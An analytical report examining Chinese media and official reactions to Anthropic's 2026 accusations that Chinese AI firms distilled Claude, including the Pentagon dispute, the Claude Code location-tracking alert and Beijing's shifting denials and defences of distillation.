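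The round-up is mainly about that order and the dispute behind it. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. On 23 February, the day Anthropic published its post, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned the company to the Pentagon and demanded that it drop its limits. Talks failed four days later. Some Chinese writers who had no sympathy for Anthropic's accusation respected its refusal, so Chinese commentary on this dispute does not reliably show what the writers thought about distillation.

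### The outlets and their limits

This section discusses five pieces of mainland commentary from that period. Two appeared on the site Guancha, in the columns Guanxin and Xinzhi Observatory. The other three came from the business and technology sites 36Kr and TMTPost and the Shanghai news outlet The Paper.

| Outlet | Ownership | Main subject of the piece |
|---|---|---|
| Guanxin (Guancha) | Private, nationalist in outlook | Distillation and the monitoring of users |
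| Xinzhi Observatory (Guancha) | Private, nationalist in outlook | Anthropic's view of both China and the Pentagon |
| 36Kr | Private | The timing of the distillation post |
| TMTPost | Private | The Pentagon dispute |
| The Paper | State-owned | The Pentagon dispute |

36Kr is privately owned, so its theory about Anthropic was not a government statement, though private Chinese outlets are still subject to censorship. The theory may not have been the site's own view either, because such sites also publish outside contributors. In June, for example, a contributor wrote in TMTPost that the distillation dispute was a battle over who controls the narrative.

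Five articles can't show what people in China thought. ChinaTalk doesn't explain how it chose them, and it translated only short passages. It paraphrases 36Kr's argument in one sentence, and searches did not find the Chinese originals. It also reports that irony was the strongest emotion on Chinese social media, but the only posts it quotes are Taiwanese.

State media seem to have said little about the accusation at first. Searches found no article about it from February or March by Xinhua or the Global Times, a nationalist state tabloid. When Chen and Zhang mentioned the accusation in the Global Times four months later, they cited the Wall Street Journal. In March, the state newspaper China Daily covered Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (Yang, 2026). The article referred to the company's "principled stance" but did not mention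 that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of distillation two weeks earlier.

Some Chinese coverage was plain reporting. Lv and Zhang reported the accusation in the same article as news that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was asking for help because it was short of computing power.

### Whether Anthropic was bargaining with the Pentagon

36Kr called Anthropic's post a lobbying document timed to the Pentagon negotiations. It said Anthropic was using the threat from China to try to win a contract dispute.

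Anthropic's statement was a lobbying document. In it, the company defended export controls and called on policymakers to act, warning that "the window to act is narrow". Anthropic also gave the story to Fox News early, which was a good way to reach Trump's supporters.

The timing also fits 36Kr's theory. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) notes that the dispute had been public for several weeks when the talks failed, so Anthropic knew its contract was in danger. Open Magazine's *Anthropic Alleges Massive AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms Amid Pentagon Tensions* reports that the post appeared before a meeting between Hegseth and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic also had a lot to protect, having raised more than $60 billion from over 200 venture capital investors, about half of it in February.

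But the date fits other theories equally well. Reuters published the claim about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips on the same day. The next day, members of a House subcommittee questioned a Commerce Department official, David Peters, about chip sales to China, according to TechInformed. Peters said that, as far as he understood, no Chinese customer had yet received an H200. OpenAI and Google had made complaints about distillation more than a week earlier, so Anthropic was joining an existing campaign.

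It is also unclear how the accusation would have helped Anthropic in the talks. Hegseth wanted fewer limits on the military's use of Claude, and fear of China is an argument for granting that. Pei-Shiue Hsieh, a Taiwanese defence analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, made this argument by asking whether the world would be safer if American companies held back and China gained an overwhelming lead in military AI. Anthropic may have hoped that looking tough on China would make it harder to blacklist. If so, the plan failed within four days, although that doesn't prove that Anthropic never had it.

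Anthropic's later accusations are better evidence against 36Kr's reading. After losing its government business, Anthropic accused Alibaba in June and several more companies in September. It would have had little reason to continue if it had raised the subject only to save a contract.

### Whether it wanted to influence chip policy

Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND, told the news site Rest of World that Anthropic might have gone public to build a case against letting Chinese companies acquire more chips. He pointed out that the post coincided with the debate over chip exports, according to TechInformed's report of his comments.

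Amodei's earlier support for export controls is stronger evidence for this than the date. He had backed them long before the Pentagon dispute, and in a January 2025 essay he called them "the most important determinant" of whether the world would have one leading AI power or two.

On 14 May 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper recommending tougher measures to slow China's AI development, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). The newspaper attributed this to anxiety about Chinese competition. That may be part of the explanation, but Amodei's essay shows that Anthropic had already supported export controls for more than a year.

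Influencing chip policy is therefore the best-supported motive of those that commentators proposed. It is also one that Anthropic hardly concealed.

### Whether it fears powerful AI in anyone's hands

The column Xinzhi Observatory argued that Anthropic had acted mainly out of principle. It said Amodei regards highly capable AI as dangerous whoever holds it, because any holder without constraints could use it for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. It traced this belief to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future.

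According to this reading, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies and refused the Pentagon for the same reason. Xinzhi Observatory conceded that Anthropic had taken part in "America's tech-competition narrative toward China" by using the language of national security.

Xinzhi Observatory's explanation fits the week's events better than 36Kr's because it accounts for Anthropic's refusal to give up its two limits as well as its distillation accusation. A company that simply wanted to please Washington would have dropped the limits. Anthropic also wrote in the post that the threat from distillation "extends beyond any single company or region", which fits Xinzhi Observatory's explanation.

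But Anthropic does not treat the two countries alike. Axios reported that the US military had already used Claude in its operations in Venezuela and Iran. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying the military for all but two uses, which it had ruled out. It bans Chinese-owned companies from using Claude for any purpose, so a Chinese-owned company in Singapore may not use it even to write accounting software.

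ChinaTalk adds that Anthropic described China as an enemy state in internal documents and pushed harder than any other company for limits on Chinese firms' computing power. Xinzhi Observatory was probably right that Anthropic sincerely fears the technology. But it was wrong to treat the nationality of whoever holds the technology as a side issue, because Anthropic evidently thinks powerful AI is much more dangerous under the Chinese government's control.

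Anyone who expects AI to become very dangerous and distrusts Beijing more than Washington has a strong reason to support export controls. Xinzhi Observatory's explanation of what Anthropic believes is therefore compatible with Wang's explanation of what it hoped to achieve.

### Commercial advantage

Several Chinese writers thought Anthropic was protecting its business. Deep News called the American accusations "defensive reactions aimed at protecting vested interests". Tian Feng, the former SenseTime researcher, told Chen and Zhang in June that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder", that is, to deny latecomers the methods that had helped it rise.

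Their article also said that Anthropic was using litigation to maintain a monopoly. Both claims were wrong, since the accusation came in a letter rather than a lawsuit, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI, Google and many others.

Xiao Qian, a scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University, made a more careful version of the argument in April in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. Xiao wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were becoming gatekeepers that could use national security to raise barriers against competitors. In Xiao's account, Washington had drawn these companies so far into its strategy that they served partly as instruments of policy.

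Anthropic was an awkward example of this, because the government had blacklisted it seven weeks earlier for refusing to cooperate. Xiao's point about gatekeeping has more support. Fudan University reported in May that the three American companies had set up a joint mechanism to counter distillation. Competitors can protect their position by agreeing on whom to exclude, but these companies may just be sharing information about fraud, as banks do.

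Anthropic does have a commercial motive, since it complained that distillation lets competitors acquire its models' abilities cheaply, but that doesn't make its concern about safety a pretence. Before the Pentagon dispute, Weijin Research, a Chinese analysis firm, had argued that putting safety first was both a moral standard for Anthropic and a commercial advantage, especially with businesses and governments. Because both motives would lead Anthropic to oppose distillation, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to its accusations.

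By September, Huxiu thought Anthropic wanted American lawmakers to ban training on another model's outputs altogether, instead of leaving the matter as a commercial dispute. Its article accused Anthropic of setting an "agenda trap" by using the term "distillation attack" for three separate things: breaking a contract, opening fake accounts and secretly forwarding users' requests.

This doesn't fit the February post well. Anthropic had not yet accused anyone of forwarding requests, and it called distillation a legitimate method. But Huxiu was right that using one name for all three blurs their differences.

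Huxiu criticized the founders of China's AI companies even more harshly, calling them technically clever and politically foolish. It argued that they saw themselves as competing in a global technology race, while their foreign competitors had already classed them as participants in a national strategy. It said they also failed to see that evidence can damage a company's value as soon as it reaches Congress, even if no court ever tests it.

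### The supply-chain label

After the talks failed, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger national security. The Pentagon formally did so on 5 March, according to Yang. Until then, the US government had applied the label only to companies from rival countries, such as the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei.

Chinese commentators saw irony in the US government treating Anthropic like a Chinese company when, in ChinaTalk's judgment, it had done more than any other Western AI company to present China as a threat. Anthropic had also seemed very powerful only weeks earlier. People were calling it "AI Thanos", after the film villain who wipes out half of all life, because its February products had alarmed investors in software companies; IBM's shares fell 13 per cent.

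ChinaTalk also saw irony in American officials punishing a company that refused to help with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, after they had spent years warning that China would use AI for both. The newsletter says Chinese audiences took this as evidence that Washington cares more about competitive advantage than democratic principle. It doesn't quote a mainland writer making that argument, so this may be partly its own interpretation.

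In the United States, Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) also pointed out that the Pentagon had not placed similar restrictions on Anthropic's Chinese rivals. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* called the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic "a legally dubious power play".

Chinese scholars mostly worried about the precedent. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Yang that punishing companies for keeping their safeguards encourages the industry to put contracts first. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said the American measures risked politicizing the technology industry worldwide. Chinese officials describe export controls in very similar terms.

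The Paper presented the dispute as a contest between Silicon Valley and Washington, and noted that over 550 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. TMTPost predicted more such conflict and concluded that advanced AI has no "neutral zone".

The Pentagon's label supports the Chinese embassy's general complaint, because using a security label to punish a domestic supplier in a contract dispute plainly stretches the idea of national security. The label has no bearing on whether MiniMax distilled Claude.

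But another Chinese reading of the affair helps Anthropic. According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers think China settled long ago that AI companies can't set their own limits on military use. If they are right, DeepSeek could hardly refuse the Chinese army as Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

### Closed models and the monitoring of users

Guanxin focused more on Anthropic's methods. Anthropic said it had traced accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and Guanxin reasoned that the company could do the same to any customer. Users of a closed model send every request to someone else's servers, along with an account name, an IP address and other metadata, and the company that runs the model can record all of this.

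Guanxin concluded that it is risky to trust a company that can "monitor, judge, and punish you at any time". The column wrote that Anthropic had accidentally become the best advertisement for open-source AI by publishing its accusation.

The premise is correct, but it applies to most online services. Developers also use monitoring to catch people who use their models for fraud or cyberattacks, which Guanxin did not mention.

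Guanxin's argument is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that Anthropic had not proved its case, though either is reasonable on its own. Deep News dismissed the tracing as unsubstantiated, while Guanxin relied on it to show how closely Anthropic can watch its users. If the tracing was as precise as Anthropic says, DeepSeek's researchers probably did use the accounts. If it wasn't, Guanxin loses its most alarming example.

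ChinaTalk found Guanxin's argument "a bit presumptuous" for another reason. The developers of open models also sell access to them through their own servers, where they can see as much of a customer's work as Anthropic can. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all run such services. If Anthropic was right in September that Moonshot had secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, both Moonshot and Anthropic may have been able to see some customers' work.

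The newsletter also answered its own objection by pointing out that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without contacting the developer. That is an advantage for a hospital or law firm that has its own servers and confidential files.

It is much less useful to an individual who wants the most capable models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. Most people would have to choose a smaller model or rent K3 from a hosting company, which could monitor them instead.

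Guanxin valued the privacy of open-weight models, but that privacy also worries Anthropic, because nobody can see what a person does with a model at home. Some critics have accused Anthropic of wanting to ban such models to protect its business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign the open letter on open models led by Nvidia's chief executive. Anthropic replied that it had "never advocated for a ban" and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

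### The Claude Code warnings

Guanxin's worry about monitoring looked more justified in the summer. In early July Anthropic confirmed that it had hidden code to track users' locations in its programming agent, Claude Code, which developers install on their own computers (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). It said it was trying to stop illicit distillation. Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused in June, told employees that it would ban the program from 10 July, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*.

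On 8 July the National Vulnerability Database, a cybersecurity platform run by China's industry ministry, warned of a "backdoor" in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Claude Code, which span April to late June. It said these versions could send users' locations and identity-related information to remote servers without consent, according to The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). The database told users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code, and advised organisations to restrict their programming tools' access to outside networks.

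According to Chow, Anthropic responded that people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code. Hale (2026) reported in *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* that the company also defended the tracking as a security necessity.

The first answer is true but mostly doesn't address the objection, which was that Anthropic had hidden the tracking. A company can exclude a country's customers without tracking them secretly. The code presumably also had to check permitted users to find the ones Anthropic wanted to exclude. The second answer is better, since distillers who knew about the check could have evaded it. But the same reasoning would excuse almost any secret monitoring, and Anthropic could at least have told customers that it checked their location without explaining how.

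The database's alert concerned the collection of locations and identifiers, and the news reports about it mention no theft of code or documents. "Backdoor" is too strong a word for this, because it usually means a concealed way into a computer that lets an outsider take control or read files.

The warning came about two weeks after news of Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, when newer versions of Claude Code were already available. If 36Kr's argument from timing is persuasive, it is also a reason to question Beijing's motives. In this case, though, the main fact was not in dispute, because Anthropic had admitted the tracking.

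The database's advice was also milder than the word "backdoor" suggests. Developers could upgrade instead of uninstalling, so the Chinese government's own platform in effect gave them a way to keep using a product that Anthropic forbids them to use.

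## Whether Beijing denies the copying or defends it

A government can answer an accusation against its companies in three ways. It can complain that the accuser has politicized a commercial dispute, deny that the companies did it, or argue that they were entitled to do it. Different evidence would defeat each answer. If Claude's responses turned up in MiniMax's training data, a denial would be false, but a justification could still be right. The complaint about politicization could be fair even if the companies were proven to have broken the law, because people can politicize a true accusation.

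In February the Chinese embassy in Washington objected only to the framing, which it said overstretched national security. After the US government took up the accusation in April, officials first issued short denials, and by September the commerce ministry was also defending distillation itself.

| Date in 2026 | American action | Who replied | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–24 April | White House memo on distillation | Embassy, foreign ministry | Denial |
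| 18 July | No single action | Foreign ministry | Objection, implied denial |
| 22–23 July | White House accusation against Moonshot | Embassy | Denial |
| 27 July | Talk of investigations and sanctions | Commerce ministry | Objection, denial, partial justification |
| 9 September | Advisory from three US agencies | Both ministries, embassy | All three |
| 20 October | Ban on Chinese AI in federal civilian agencies | Commerce ministry | Objection |

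### Short denials, April to July

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says the bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and list those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. The next day Michael Kratsios released the White House memo, which described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and promised to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

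The embassy said it opposed "the baseless allegations" and that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights" (Alper and Khanna, 2026, *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*, Reuters). PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'* quotes the embassy as calling the accusations "pure slander", followed by the same line about intellectual property. These may be two statements or two versions of the same statement.

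Bloomberg raised the memo at the Chinese foreign ministry's press conference on 24 April, asking about "industrial-scale stealing" of American intellectual property. Guo Jiakun replied that such allegations were groundless and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026* (2026). He denied that China stole, but Bloomberg had not asked whether DeepSeek trained on Claude's answers. An official who believed it had, but considered this neither theft nor the state's doing, could have given the same reply.

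President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July and urged all sides to oppose overstretching the concept of national security in AI, according to the Global Times report *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026). The embassy had used the same phrase in February, but the report does not connect Xi's remark with distillation.

The foreign ministry did mention distillation the next day. Phoenix Television reported the ministry as saying that certain countries and companies were hyping the "so-called" concept of distillation to belittle China's ability to innovate, with thoroughly bad intentions. The broadcaster didn't name the speaker. It was probably Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, who addressed the conference's governance meeting that day and made similar points about openness. The official summary, *Assistant Foreign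 Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), leaves out the remark, perhaps because the ministry preferred a friendlier record of a meeting that drew representatives from around 80 countries and international organisations.

The remark came two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, but it did not respond to any particular American action. It mainly attacked the accusers' motives. The denial was only implied, because a company can do original research and still distil a competitor's model.

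On 22 July Kratsios was much more specific, accusing Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He also said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist. Liu Chang, the embassy's spokesperson, called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded", according to TVB News' *Chinese embassy refutes US claim Moonshot steals from Anthropic model* (2026).

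This is the closest the embassy came to denying a particular act, because Kratsios had named the company, the model it allegedly copied and the model it built. If "entirely" covers everything Kratsios said, Liu was also denying the claim about chips. The embassy had not denied anything in February, when Reuters asked about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips. But Liu gave no reasons, and a denial about Fable would still be true if Moonshot had trained K3 on Anthropic's older Opus models instead.

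### The commerce ministry's July statement

The first long official reply came on 27 July, after senior American officials had talked publicly of investigating and sanctioning Chinese AI companies. It contained the only factual argument in any of these statements. The ministry said Chinese models had come out very close to the American ones and some were already ahead in certain capabilities. It later mentioned front-end coding, the programming of the parts of a website or app that users see.

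A Moonshot employee had already made the argument from release dates. That argument counts against the claim about Fable but not claims about older models. Being ahead in some skills doesn't rule out distillation either.

The ministry also said the American practices "lack factual basis, have no legal grounding, and apply double standards in practice" (the wording of its official English text, *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*). It called them "a typical form of AI hegemonism".

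CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation with a short commentary, interprets the ministry's statement as flatly rejecting the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models. The ministry's wording is a little weaker. "These practices" refers to the labels that American officials had put on Chinese companies and to the officials' threats of sanctions. In the Chinese original, one of those labels is "relying on" distillation, but the official English version omits "relying on". A company can use distillation without relying on it. Most readers would still take the statement as a denial, and the ministry presumably wanted them to, but the ministry did not say in it that no Chinese company had distilled an American model.

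The embassy had responded to the accusations about Moonshot several days before the Ministry of Commerce did, although CSET calls the ministry's statement the first direct Chinese government response. The ministry's reply was the first of these to include a justification. It said that large American multinationals regarded distillation as a widely used technique. Nvidia's chief executive had said so in an open letter three days earlier, but the ministry left out the letter's call for remedies against unlawful extraction.

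### September's replies to the American agencies

The joint advisory of 8 September was more detailed than earlier American accusations. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the three agencies wrote that Chinese developers had routed requests "through multiple pathways to gain unauthorized access" and had bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams of developers.

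The foreign ministry and the embassy replied much as they had in April. Mao Ning credited China's AI to self-reliance and open cooperation, and urged the United States to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026). Chan's report for the Associated Press has "unfounded accusations" where the official English transcript has "false allegations". An unfounded accusation may still turn out to be true, but the difference may only be one of translation. Liu Chang told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that "hyping" distillation was a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, according to its *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026). Guo had used nearly the same words in April.

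The Next Web pointed out that the foreign ministry had not addressed the allegations against each company, the account of how requests were routed or the shared subscriptions. The commerce ministry's reply the same day was far longer, but it did not address any of these points either.

The ministry stated both the denial and the justification more plainly than in July. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter about China, published the full statement in Chinese and English. The ministry says the allegations of "industrial-scale" distillation have "neither a factual nor a legal basis". This time it rejected the accusation itself, not only American labels and threats.

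The ministry then called distillation "a common practice through which AI models learn from one another" and a neutral method that developers use worldwide. It said the technique helps models learn efficiently and could bring the benefits of AI to developing countries. The ministry was now itself saying that distillation was normal, which in July it had left to American companies. In the Chinese text, which is slightly stronger than the English, it said that model companies around the world, including American ones, "are all using it", which read literally includes the Chinese companies.

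The ministry also complained that certain American AI companies imposed unfair terms on users, "such as broad geographic restrictions", and suspected Washington of using the distillation charge to endorse those terms. The Chinese phrase for such terms, 霸王条款, means "overlord clauses" and is commonly used to complain about powerful sellers. The English summary in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) omits this passage, though it is the part most relevant to Anthropic, which bans Chinese-owned customers.

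It is also the closest any official came to discussing the fraudulent accounts. Disliking a seller's terms does not normally entitle a customer to buy under false names, though getting round Anthropic's regional ban may seem less blameworthy if the ban is unfair. Anthropic also forbids customers everywhere to train competing models on Claude's answers, so the campaigns would have been forbidden even without the regional ban.

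The ministry threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies. No countermeasure tied to distillation has come to light. After talks with Washington, the ministry on 9 November suspended its export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Those controls date from April 2025 and are unrelated to distillation, but extending the suspension suggests that Beijing did not want the distillation dispute to upset the trade truce.

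The latest known official statement about American action against Chinese AI companies is from 20 October, after Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. The commerce ministry called the order "a typical act of overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It also objected to new American sanctions over "theft of trade secrets". Those sanctions concerned five companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing intellectual property, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), so they were not a punishment for distillation.

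When the ministry returned to its February formula in October, it didn't mention distillation, so it wasn't backing away from its September denial. The order was a government restriction justified by national security, and the ministry uses the formula for that kind of measure.

### Whether the denial and the defence can both be true

Commenting on the July statement, CSET noted that the ministry rejected the accusation while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. These positions may seem inconsistent, since the second implies that Chinese companies do distill models.

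The two positions are compatible because the American accusation has several parts. It holds that Chinese companies:

1. trained on the outputs of American models;
2. did so on an industrial scale;
3. had no right to do so.

The ministry can reject the whole accusation if any one of these is false, and it did not say which one it meant. The most natural consistent reading of its statements is that it accepts that Chinese companies distil, as companies elsewhere do, but denies that this is theft. On that reading, MiniMax could have exchanged 13 million messages with Claude, as Anthropic alleged, and the ministry could still say that the accusation of theft had no basis.

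The ministry might instead have been disputing the scale, since it put "industrial-scale" in quotation marks, though it offered no figures of its own. It could argue that about the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, but hardly about MiniMax's total or the 12.1 million Anthropic later attributed to DeepSeek.

The ministry may also have been arguing, as defence lawyers often do, that the copying didn't happen and would have been legal anyway. That isn't dishonest, but a lawyer would normally introduce the second argument with "even if", and the ministry did not.

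The view that the companies engaged only in ordinary distillation doesn't explain how they got Claude accounts. A Chinese developer can lawfully distil some American models, for example by downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss and training on its answers. But Anthropic doesn't sell Claude to Chinese-owned companies, so even a small, harmless experiment would have required some way round the ban.

Anthropic may have attributed resellers' traffic to the wrong companies. Or the companies' programmers may have been using Claude to write software, which would have broken the regional rules without being distillation. That could explain premium subscriptions shared among developers, but not the near-identical requests that Anthropic says came from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The remaining option is to admit the false accounts and defend them by arguing that the ban was unfair, as the ministry's complaint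 about geographic restrictions partly suggests.

Chinese officials have not adopted any of these explanations. None of their statements from April to September defends a company by name or mentions the accounts, although Kratsios had complained about them in his April memo.

### The claim that American companies distil Chinese models

The commerce ministry also said in its July statement, "It is understood that many U.S. AI companies have distilled Chinese models", but did not name one. In September it added that the distillation was extensive and that American companies' own research reports disclosed it, but again it gave no names.

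There is some evidence for the claim. It is publicly known that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 data to train its Inkling model, and this is distillation in the sense used here. Cursor's Composer 2 is a better-known example, but it is not distillation. One good example is not enough to support the words "many" or "extensive".

Figures about the popularity of Chinese models don't show that American developers distilled them. Fudan University reported in May that developers had made more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 27,000 from Meta's Llama. But a derivative usually starts from a model's parameters, as Composer 2 did, and the figure doesn't show how many of the developers were American. The nearly 200 American start-ups that the ministry cited in July wanted to keep their access to Chinese models, but that isn't evidence that they had distilled them.

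Even if the ministry's claim is entirely true, it doesn't show a double standard. The ministry said that American companies can use Chinese open-source models for research and development. Companies that do so have permission, while Anthropic gave the Chinese companies none. The ministry named no case of an American developer using false accounts to collect answers from a Chinese service that had banned it, which would be a closer parallel.

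The counter-accusation is more useful against Americans who call all training on another model's outputs theft. That standard would make Thinking Machines a thief too, which is absurd.

### Why officials said more after April

No Chinese official is known to have explained why the foreign ministry said it was "not familiar" with Anthropic's accusation in February but rejected a White House accusation within a day. The explanation that follows is inferred from the timing and wording of the statements.

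The simplest explanation is that foreign ministries respond to other governments, not to companies. Anthropic was complaining about other companies, and a formal reply would have turned a commercial dispute into a diplomatic one. In April the accuser was the White House, and Bloomberg's question was about an accusation against China itself. The State Department also sent a cable instructing American diplomats worldwide to raise the matter with their host governments, according to Fudan University's account of a Reuters report. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. If Beijing had still said nothing, other governments would have heard only the American side.

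But this can't be the whole explanation, because officials will evidently criticise a company when it suits them. In September 2025 the ministry commented on Anthropic's tighter ban, which was also a company's decision, and in July it blamed "companies" as well as countries for hyping distillation.

The threat of penalties probably mattered more. Anthropic could close accounts and ask Washington to act, but it couldn't sanction anyone. By late April a House committee had approved a bill that could lead to sanctions. In July Bessent was talking about a blacklist, and five days after his post the commerce ministry spoke of taking "all necessary measures". Chinese replies became longer and angrier as the American threats became more concrete, but they added almost nothing about the facts, even after the advisory had given officials much more to rebut.

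President Trump's visit to Beijing is a weaker explanation for the silence in February. Caution before the summit would have been a stronger reason for silence in April, when the visit was only weeks away, yet Guo called the allegations groundless that month. By then officials had also had two months to agree on an answer, which may have mattered as much as who made the accusation.
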